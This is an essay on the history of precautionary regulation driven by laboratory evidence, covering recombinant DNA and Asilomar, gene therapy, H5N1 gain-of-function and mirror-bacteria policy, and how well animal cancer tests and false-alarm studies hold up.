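The concern had started when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria got into people and gave them cancer, and Berg cancelled the experiment, according to Time's *Doomsday*. New enzymes then made DNA much easier to join, so many other laboratories could soon try similar work.

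The letter asked scientists to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that bacteria could copy. It also asked for an international meeting and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it, although many scientists protested. The closest precedent *Time* could find was from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. Several of the biologists who signed the letter, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, were leaders in the research they wanted to pause, so they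 were harder to dismiss as outsiders or rivals.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss recombinant DNA research. They disagreed about how dangerous the work was, and some thought it was not dangerous at all. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they might have to pay damages if laboratory workers fell ill. The next day, most of the scientists voted to let research resume with precautions.

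The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommends matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. It says these estimates would be partly intuitive at first but would improve with experience. It also recommends using bacteria and viruses that can hardly multiply outside a laboratory, so that safety does not depend only on careful staff and good equipment.

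NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Limited access, with protective cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
| P3 | Air that flows inwards, with protective cabinets for all open work |
| P4 | A sealed area with airlocks and closed cabinets, where staff shower before leaving |

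The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. EK1 meant K-12, a common laboratory strain. EK2 meant a weakened version, of which no more than one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 meant that animal tests had confirmed the weakness. Scientists could trade physical containment for biological containment, or the reverse. Most experiments with DNA from monkeys or people, for example, needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The guidelines banned some work, including experiments with genes for potent toxins and any deliberate release into the environment.

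NIH did not need a new statute, because it could attach conditions to its grants. The guidelines therefore did not bind companies that paid for their own research, though many followed them voluntarily.

### Cambridge and Congress

Some people who lived near laboratories were not satisfied with the guidelines. In the summer of 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. The city council asked Harvard and MIT to pause such work and appointed a board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, to study the question. After months of hearing experts, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The city made its conditions law the next month, and several other places passed their own rules.

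Congress considered more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts wanted an independent commission to regulate the research. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) records twelve days of hearings between March and September. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none became law. Specialists in gut bacteria who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in the autumn.

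The familiar view that disasters drive regulation would explain why no bill passed, since there had been no accident, but not why strict national guidelines were already in force.

### Testing the fear in mice

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH led the most direct test of the danger that had worried Berg's colleagues. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in newborn rodents. It infects mice very readily, and infected mice make easily detected antibodies, so the test would probably detect even a rare infection.

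In a P4 laboratory, the team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then later checked the mice's blood for antibodies. For comparison, they gave other mice the virus itself or its DNA alone.

Tiny amounts of the virus infected mice, and so did larger amounts of its DNA when the team injected it. But no mice that received living bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA became infected. Some preparations with two copies infected mice after injection, though far less efficiently than the virus. The team reported in *Science* in March 1979 that putting the viral DNA into *E. coli* had made it many orders of magnitude less infectious than the virus.

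NIH had already relaxed its guidelines in December 1978. By then American scientists had carried out more than 250 recombinant DNA investigations with no known illness. Officials probably knew the early polyoma results, but the published papers did more to justify NIH's next step, which was to move most K-12 experiments down to P1 in January 1980. Within a few years most recombinant DNA work was exempt from special review.

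The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that NIH was reading too much into these experiments. The injected preparations showed that viral DNA could sometimes cause infection by a new route, and nobody had tested other viruses, other bacteria, or genes that might make bacteria produce harmful proteins. They were right that testing one virus in one weakened bacterial strain could not settle all those questions. But Rowe and Martin had chosen this case because infection would be easy to see, and the result counted strongly against the original fear about tumour viruses.

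### Who chose the question

Historians and politicians have also criticised how scientists defined the problem. Asilomar's organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so discussion focused mostly on laboratory accidents. Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists had been making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright later argued that biologists narrowed the question further after 1976, from many organisms and kinds of harm, including illness among laboratory staff, to whether K-12 could start an epidemic. Biologists used the reassuring answer to that question to oppose legislation.

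Avoiding outside control seems to have been one of their aims, since Berg warned the Asilomar meeting that others might impose standards if its recommendations looked self-serving. But the narrow agenda also let participants agree on containment in four days, which they could hardly have done for biological weapons. The Cambridge board, whose members had no careers at stake, heard the same evidence and reached much the same conclusion about safety.

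James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to regard the alarm as a mistake. The good safety record doesn't show whether he was right, because it would look the same whether the precautions had worked or had never been necessary. The guidelines were easy to correct because NIH could revise them every few months as evidence arrived. By contrast, the FDA still has to apply the Delaney clause to rat tumours that it considers irrelevant to people.

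### Gene therapy: the monkeys and Jesse Gelsinger

By the 1990s doctors were trying to treat inherited diseases with recombinant DNA. In *gene therapy*, a doctor gives a patient a working copy of a faulty gene, often inside a virus that scientists have altered to carry it. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, against OTC deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood.

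Their application reported that three monkeys had died of severe liver inflammation and a clotting disorder after receiving an earlier, stronger version of the virus, at about 20 times the highest dose the team planned to give people. Two members of NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had grown out of the 1974 letter, thought the trial was too risky for its volunteers. The volunteers would be adults with mild disease who could not expect to benefit. An ethicist had advised against treating dying babies because their parents might be too desperate to consent freely.

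The researchers replied that they had weakened the virus and would use far less of it. They also agreed to infuse it into a vein to reduce harm to the liver, and the committee approved the trial. But Seachrist reports in BioWorld that the team and FDA reviewers later switched to the artery that feeds the liver, so that less virus would reach the reproductive organs, where it might cause changes that children could inherit. This undid the committee's precaution, and the researchers did not go back to the committee.

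The trial tested six rising doses, with three patients planned at each. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona who controlled his disease with diet and medicine, received the highest dose on September 13, 1999. By the next day he had jaundice, severe inflammation and a clotting disorder, symptoms that resembled those of the monkeys. He died on September 17. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* attributes his death to a severe immune reaction to the virus.

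According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, investigators found that the team had promised the FDA stricter entry criteria but never adopted them. The team also did not promptly report serious side effects in two earlier patients or put the study on hold as the rules required. Gelsinger's tests had shown poor liver function before treatment. The consent form he signed did not mention the monkeys' deaths, although an earlier version had.

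The FDA suspended the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000, using the power over human trials that it had gained after thalidomide. That March the FDA and NIH introduced plans for closer monitoring of gene therapy trials everywhere. Officials had also learned that investigators in trials with similar viruses had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to NIH, or about 6 per cent.

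The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death* describes an NIH proposal to require researchers to report deaths and serious adverse events within 15 days. NIH's final rules, in 2001, kept the 15-day deadline for most events that were serious, unexpected and possibly linked to the treatment, but shortened it to seven days if those events were fatal or life-threatening.

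The animal evidence had changed the trial's design but had not stopped the trial. The reviewers' reasoning was defensible because a lower dose of a weaker virus ought to be safer, and doctors can hardly demand a hundredfold safety margin from a treatment that may not work at one-hundredth of the dose. But they could not tell from three monkeys how quickly the danger would fall as the dose was lowered, or how much it would vary between patients. Prompt reports on the earlier patients might have partly answered those questions. The death led officials to enforce researchers' existing duties and add new ones, but Congress passed no statute in response.

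### When the finding is the hazard

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The experiments suggested that it could evolve in nature to spread more easily. Ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air survived, so the results were less alarming than some of the first headlines suggested.

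A tumour in a laboratory rat doesn't endanger the public, but these experiments had produced viruses that might start a pandemic if they escaped. The published details might also help others make these viruses. AI evaluations can create a similar problem when the test itself causes an incident.

In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details of two flu papers. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers and hearing more about their value for public health, though six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. Both papers appeared within three months.

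At the end of March the government issued its first policy on *dual-use research of concern*, meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Agencies had to review the projects they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, looking for seven kinds of result, such as making a germ spread more easily. The flu researchers ended their pause in January 2013, after about a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* links the further rules of February 2013 to the same dispute.

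Nobody had fallen ill, so the laboratory result is the best explanation for the 2012 policy. The government had paid for both teams' research, but the board reviewed it late, when the viruses already existed and the papers were nearly ready to print.

### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, because one laboratory had sent others samples it wrongly believed were dead. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington. The CDC then disclosed that it had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, where the sample killed chickens.

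No worker became ill in any of these cases, so for people they were near misses. On October 17 the White House cited the recent accidents and paused new funding for *gain-of-function* experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered experiments likely to make these viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals through the air.

None of the accidents involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, but they showed that even leading government laboratories made basic mistakes, as critics of the ferret experiments had warned. The accidents therefore explain the timing of the pause but not its scope, which came from the 2011 experiments.

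The critics also had figures. Later that year the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby used records from US laboratories that handled dangerous germs under high containment, which showed four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year. They assumed that an infection with an easily spread flu virus would lead to a wide outbreak between 5 and 60 per cent of the time. That gives a yearly chance for each laboratory of between

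0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or between one in 10,000 and about one in 800. Fouchier objected that these records came from laboratories with weaker precautions than his own, and thought the true risk negligible. Each side was extrapolating, since no laboratory had ever had an accident with one of the altered viruses.

### From one policy to the next

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing such projects before it funded them. The framework applied only to enhanced versions of pathogens likely to cause a pandemic, and the department's reviewers had received only a few projects under it by 2023.

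COVID-19 then made the subject far more political. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) says that the pandemic and concerns about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, China, spurred the policy of May 2024. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. Nobody has shown that the research the policy restricts contributed to the pandemic, but officials changed the rules because an accident was plausible enough to worry them.

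The 2024 policy covered more pathogens than the 2017 framework, and work on extinct germs would get the strictest review. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) explain that the policy did not directly regulate privately funded research but directed institutions receiving any federal money for life science to apply similar oversight to their other projects.

The policy never took effect. It was due to start on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain countries.

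NIH (2025) announced in June that it would end its support for such projects abroad where oversight was inadequate, and suspend others. The suspensions unexpectedly affected tuberculosis research. Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and said an NIH official had flagged another 172. Tuberculosis is already common, and scientists need to learn how it resists drugs, but the order's broad definition covered any work that might make a germ more resistant.

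The deadline for the new policy passed in September 2025. Reason (2025) quoted an observer who saw no practical reason for the delay. The U.S. government published the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

The new policy bans federal funding for work with any biological agent, not just those on a list, if the work is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. If experts would expect a project to produce such an outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", an independent board must first check that the project falls outside the ban. Scientists who break the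 rules, and their institutions, can lose federal funding for up to five years. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern.

The policy's effects depend much on how officials read these phrases. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the policy will hinder responses to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Both objections have merit. The 2012 list was easy to apply but missed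 any germ not on it, and the new definition closes that gap by leaving more to judgement.

Agencies had 120 days, until November 17, 2026, to issue detailed guidance. In its running list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers in mid-November to watch for NIH's requirements. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, research that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous stays paused until the agency sets those requirements. Some projects have therefore been on hold for more than a year.

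NIH also plans to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biohazards, not only those with altered DNA, and would ease the rules for low-risk work. An unmodified anthrax sample, like the one the CDC mishandled in 2014, can be far more dangerous than most recombinant bacteria.

### Mirror bacteria

The newest warning concerns *mirror bacteria*, which are hypothetical. Many biological molecules could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

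On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* against making a mirror bacterium. They also published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes the scientists as writing that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence shows otherwise.

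Experiments have shown that mirror versions of proteins tend to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, which is why drug researchers like them, as BBC Science Focus explains. Extending these findings from single molecules to a whole bacterium is an inference. Scarce food could limit a mirror bacterium's growth, since many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports the counterargument that mirror bacteria might spread anyway for lack of predators, and that someone could engineer them to use ordinary nutrients.

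Scientists cannot settle the matter with the usual test, because it would require making a mirror bacterium and exposing animals to it. Rowe and Martin could test Berg's fear in a sealed laboratory with a mouse virus that posed little threat to people. There is no substitute for a mirror bacterium that is as similar and as harmless, though studies of mirror molecules can test parts of the argument.

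In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, calls mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. The 2024 warning also described the organisms as at least a decade away. But the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make them was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the necessary parts. The main disagreement is therefore about how early to stop, because a ban on the steps towards mirror organisms might hinder drug research considerably, while a ban on only the finished organisms would not hinder it at all.

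Institutions have responded quickly to mirror cells, given that nobody has yet made one or been harmed by one. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making them and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy refused to fund such work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a first step towards government action.

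The United States went further in July 2026, 19 months after the warning. A footnote in its policy on high-risk research counts creating mirror organisms as making a biological agent more harmful, so federal agencies may not fund it. Nobody had to give up a product or a project, since the scientists behind the warning believe that no one is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Officials were also already rewriting the rules on dangerous pathogens, largely because of COVID-19, so they could add the footnote to a policy they were going to publish anyway.

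The footnote does not stop a company or a private donor from paying for the same work. The U.S. government acknowledges in the policy that ending all dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever funds it, would take further legislation. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long, and warn against relying on countermeasures if prevention fails.

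## What made laboratory evidence enough

The US barred federal funding for mirror bacteria 19 months after scientists warned about them, but it didn't revoke approval for Red No. 3 in food until 38 years after researchers reported tumours in rats. Neither had any known victims. The table compares such delays. A "binding response" is the first law, ban, limit or funding condition that tightened control because of the hazard.

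| Case | First laboratory warning | First recognised harm | First binding response | Years from warning to response | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide | By 1937 | 1937 | 1938, statute | Uncertain | Deaths |
| Delaney clause | By 1955 | None | 1958, statute | 3 or more | Animal tumours |
| Thalidomide | 1962 | 1961 | 1962, statute | Under 1 | Birth defects, mostly abroad |
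| Cyclamate | 1969 | None | 1969, ban | Under 1 | Rat tumours |
| Vinyl chloride | 1961 (liver), 1970 (cancer) | Early 1960s (bones), 1974 (cancer) | 1974, limit | 13 or 4 | Deaths, then animal tumours |
| Aldrin and dieldrin | Early 1960s | None | 1974, suspension | About 12 | Mouse tumours |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 (a conjecture) | None | 1976, funding condition | 2 | Scientists' warning |
| Tris | By 1976 | None | 1977, ban | About 1 | Mutations and animal tumours |
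| Saccharin | By 1977 | None | 1977, statute (label) | Uncertain | Rat tumours, then protests |
| DBCP | 1961 (published) | 1977 | 1977, limit | 16 | Sterile workers |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1985 | 1978, aerosol ban | 4 | Chemistry and models |
| Formaldehyde foam | 1979 | 1976 (irritation) | 1982, ban (overturned) | 3 | Rat tumours and complaints |
| Dinoseb | 1986 | By 1983 (poisoning) | 1986, suspension | Under 1 | Birth defects in rabbits |
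| Gene therapy | Before the trial | 1999 | 2000, suspension | Uncertain | A death |
| Altered bird flu | 2011 | None | 2012, funding condition | 1 | The experiments themselves |
| DCPA | By 2013, 2022 (fetuses) | None | 2024, suspension | 11 or 2 | Fetal rats |
| Red No. 3 in food | 1987 | None | 2025, ban | 38 | Rat tumours and a petition |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024 (an inference) | None | 2026, funding condition | 2 | Scientists' warning |

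In the five cases where deaths or injuries prompted the rule, the response came within a year of someone linking the harm to the product. Where laboratory evidence prompted it, the delay ranged from days to decades. Recognised harm therefore seems to prompt rules more reliably, but this comparison covers only famous rules and leaves out harms that led to none. For example, company doctors knew in the 1960s that the finger bones of PVC workers were dissolving, but no rule resulted.

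### Statutes and decisions

The familiar account of how tragedy leads to regulation is mainly about statutes. In the version *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* takes from the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, a dramatic event stirs up public opinion, which pushes elected officials to act. An agency that can already ban a product does not need a public outcry to do so, so laboratory evidence should count for more in its decisions.

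The cases mostly fit this pattern. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed mass harm, and poisonings helped get the chemicals act of 1976 through Congress. Laboratory evidence was the main cause of eight of the 11 agency decisions in the table that restricted a product or a trial.

Congress did legislate without victims at least three times, but each time it was politically easy. Delaney added his clause to a food bill that was about to pass, and officials had said the clause changed nothing. The 1977 provision on ozone was part of wider amendments to the Clean Air Act. The saccharin law of the same year replaced a ban with a label, which was what most voters wanted. State and city legislators also acted early, in Oregon on aerosols and in Cambridge on recombinant DNA.

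Vinyl chloride, DBCP and gene therapy are exceptions in the other direction, because officials had the power to act and some animal evidence but did not act until people were harmed. With DBCP and gene therapy, officials had taken the animal evidence into account. They approved DBCP with a recommended limit based on rat studies, and they approved the gene therapy trial because its doses were far below those that had killed monkeys. The injuries showed that these extrapolations had been too optimistic.

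Recombinant DNA fits neither half of the claim. Congress passed no statute, and the biologists had no experiment that showed a danger. NIH had no regulatory power over laboratories, but it could attach conditions to its grants. It is more accurate to say that evidence leads to new rules, even without victims, when somebody can act on it without a new law or when legislators have little to lose by passing one.

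### Conditions that look necessary

Someone with the power to act has to receive the result in a form that shows why it matters. This is the clearest difference between Tris and vinyl chloride. The ban on Tris came within three months of Blum and Ames's article in *Science*. The vinyl chloride companies kept the Italian results confidential and played down the danger when they briefed NIOSH in private. The EPA suspended dinoseb and DCPA after companies sent it their data, so wide publicity is not essential. It is not enough either, because DBCP stayed on sale for 16 years after toxicologists published the rat results.

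The people who have to change their behaviour also need an alternative they can accept. The clearest comparison among these cases is between cyclamate and saccharin, two sweeteners linked to the same kind of tumour in rats and subject to the same clause. Congress blocked the ban on saccharin, which had no substitute, but not the ban on cyclamate, which did.

Sometimes officials can reduce a danger without removing the product. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how the US handled nitrites, which protect cured meat from the bacterium that causes botulism but can form cancer-causing nitrosamines. No single substitute did everything nitrites did, so in 1978 the Department of Agriculture cut the amount in bacon and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the formation of nitrosamines. Within a year after monitoring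 began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines.

The same condition helps explain why the vinyl chloride limits held. In a contribution to the history by Soffritti and colleagues, the British campaigner Charlie Clutterbuck points out that Britain had only about a dozen plants to clean up and that the industry was used to large investments. The related solvent trichloroethylene was in every engineering workshop and would have been much harder to control.

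Dinoseb is the main counterexample, since growers in the Northwest insisted they had no alternative. They won a temporary reprieve in court but lost once the last manufacturers gave up. Affordable substitutes may therefore be necessary only when the people who would bear the cost can keep fighting.

### Conditions that help

The burden of proof mattered most when sellers resisted. Federal appeals courts reviewed restrictions on aldrin and formaldehyde foam that were based on evidence of tumours in rodents, and both courts asked whether the agency had substantial evidence. The court in the aldrin case accepted an imprecise extrapolation because Shell had to show that aldrin was safe. The court in the foam case demanded precise data from the commission, which had to show that the foam was dangerous. Other differences may have contributed, including the judges, the commission's poor sample of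 homes, and the fact that the aldrin order was only a suspension.

Agencies restricted Tris and CFC aerosols even though they bore the burden of proof, but most sellers had already started to give those products up. Asbestos makers fought, and the EPA lost the case after ten years of proceedings and 45,000 pages of documents, as the philosopher Carl Cranor (2018) notes in *The interaction of science and law in protecting the public’s health*. Cranor sums up premarket laws as "no data, no market" and the alternative as "no data, no protections". About 22,000 new chemicals went on sale in the US after 1976 with little known about their toxicity.

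Requiring sellers to prove safety achieves little if they face no penalty for missing data, as the six-year delay over DCPA showed. The European Union has required basic test data for chemicals for almost two decades, but Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* reports that most of it is still missing. Cranor adds that once the FDA has approved a drug, the agency bears the burden of showing that the drug is unsafe.

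Laws that set in advance which findings would trigger a ban also made a difference. Regulators treated the same pesticide residue differently in grapes and raisins because of the Delaney clause. Red No. 3 is an even clearer example, since the clause was the FDA's only reason for banning it. But agencies restricted aldrin, Tris and dinoseb without such a rule, and Congress overrode the clause for saccharin.

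Red No. 3 also shows the value of an organised petitioner. The FDA had the tumour data and the legal trigger for decades, but acted only after CSPI and its allies filed a petition. The regulation of vinyl chloride also suggests that organised pressure matters. Clutterbuck describes an American union that campaigned for no detectable exposure, while British unions were more concerned with compensation. The US imposed a limit of 1 ppm, while Britain recommended 25 ppm in a code of practice that was less legally binding. The countries also had different institutions, so the unions alone do not explain the difference.

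Data on human exposure helped agencies defend their rules. The Supreme Court rejected OSHA's 1 ppm limit for benzene in 1980, and OSHA imposed the same limit in 1987 after estimating the risk at actual exposures. In the early 1970s surveys found dieldrin in almost every sample of human fat, and the EPA suspended it in 1974. Exposure data alone did much less. PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick and stain-resistant coatings, are in the blood of about 97 per cent of Americans. According to Legal Planet, two large manufacturers have known of possible health problems for about 50 years. But PFAS were already on sale in 1976, so the law effectively presumed them safe, and the EPA did not set drinking-water limits for six of them until 2024.

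Independent testing mattered less for evidence of harm than for evidence of safety. The manufacturer's scientists found the tumours that led to the cyclamate ban, and a laboratory funded by chemical companies found the nasal cancers from formaldehyde. Officials have little reason to distrust a result that hurts whoever paid for it, but more reason to question a reassuring one. In *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, a 2024 report, drug regulators called eight of 45 two-year rat studies equivocal. The companies had reported seven of those eight as negative.

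### Conditions the cases cannot separate

Most of the products that agencies restricted without known victims were suspected carcinogens or threatened unborn children. Warnings in 1961 about liver damage from vinyl chloride and shrunken testes from DBCP led to no binding limit on workers' exposure. Officials may need a more frightening harm before they act, but the lack of a limit may also be because OSHA did not exist in 1961. Even after the National Cancer Institute reported in 1975 that DBCP caused cancer in animals, the product's label did not change for two years.

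Timing causes a similar problem. Seven of the 18 responses in the table date from 1974 to 1978. Soffritti and colleagues attribute the quick action on vinyl chloride partly to new agencies and to a period of union and environmental activism. Officials in the 1970s may have been more willing to act, whatever the evidence on a particular chemical.

### How well animal tests predict human cancer

A ban based on tumours in rats makes sense only if such tumours help predict cancer in people. James Huff, a toxicologist who contributed to the same history of vinyl chloride, defends the tests on the grounds that every known human carcinogen that scientists could test adequately also caused cancer in animals. He adds that animal tests identified nearly a third of human carcinogens first.

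*Are animal models predictive for humans?* (Shanks, Greek and Greek, 2009) accepts the first point but argues that it means little by itself, because a test that labelled every chemical a carcinogen would also catch all the dangerous ones. Regulators also need to know how many of the chemicals that cause cancer in animals do so in people.

Shanks and colleagues cite a 1993 survey of 780 chemicals and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had reviewed. Of these, 502 had at least limited evidence of causing cancer in animals, and IARC classed 104 as definite or probable human carcinogens. They repeat a calculation that puts the success rate of animal evidence in predicting human carcinogens at around 7 per cent, but 104 out of 502 is 21 per cent. Even 21 per cent may understate the success rate, because a chemical can stay off the list of human carcinogens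 when nobody has studied enough exposed people.

The answer also depends on which agency classifies the substances. *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws* (Manuppello and Willett, 2008), written on behalf of the campaign group PETA, discusses more than 500 tests by the National Toxicology Program, in which 259 substances caused cancer in at least one group of animals. The programme later classed 89 of these substances (34 per cent) as known or probable human carcinogens, while the EPA classed 40 (15 per cent) and IARC 16 (6 per cent) that way.

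Regulators can reduce false alarms by requiring evidence of tumours in more than one species, but they will then miss more real carcinogens. Shanks and colleagues quote an analysis of the programme's tests in which nine of ten known human carcinogens caused tumours in rats or mice. Of the six tested in both species, only three caused tumours in both. The sample is tiny, but it shows the trade-off.

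Cancer tests in rats and mice do not always agree. *Inter-species comparisons of carcinogenicity* (Purchase, 1980) compared results for 250 chemicals, usually in those two species, and found agreement for 82 per cent. About half the chemicals caused cancer in each species, so chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. The tests are therefore informative. Among chemicals that caused cancer in both species, 64 per cent did so at the same site in the body. Purchase, who worked for the chemical company ICI, nevertheless warned that extrapolating from a single species to people could lead to substantial errors.

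Comparisons between animals and people have to use a smaller set of agents. Krewski, Rice and colleagues started with 111 known human carcinogens in *Concordance between sites of tumor development in humans and in experimental animals*. According to IARC, they could compare tumour sites for only 60, because the rest lacked strong enough animal evidence or a specified site.

Other scientists worry that the standard test misses too much. In *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens*, Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008) propose dosing animals from before birth until 30 months or natural death. Manuppello and Willett reply that older animals develop more tumours anyway, which would make the results harder to interpret.

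On this record, animal cancer tests are useful for identifying substances that may cause cancer in people, but they measure the size of the risk poorly. A positive result can justify giving up a product that is easy to replace. If a ban would be expensive, regulators need further evidence about exposure or about how the tumours arise.

### How often the alarm was false

Critics of precaution say that acting on such evidence produces many needless rules. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested this by examining 88 cases that other writers had described as overreactions. It counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The researchers looked first at reviews by international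 bodies, then at national reviews, then at individual studies.

Hansen and Tickner list their verdict on every case, which gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the first two resemble chemical regulation. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

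Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and Tickner's review labels highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measured facts. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and some of their verdicts are debatable. They list Tris as an alarm without regulation, although the CPSC banned it, and cyclamate as unsettled, although the FDA's own cancer committee had cleared it.

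The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that IARC had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to people. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, and governments had acted in each, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36 of 88, or from 5 to 41 per cent. The 88 cases came from critics looking for mistakes, so neither figure is an error rate for precautionary rules in general. The review shows that many favourite examples of overreaction are weak, but not that false alarms are rare.

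Some false alarms led to harm. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. Experiments on volunteers and monkeys had already suggested that the virus was mild, and one government adviser had proposed stockpiling the vaccine until the threat was clearer.

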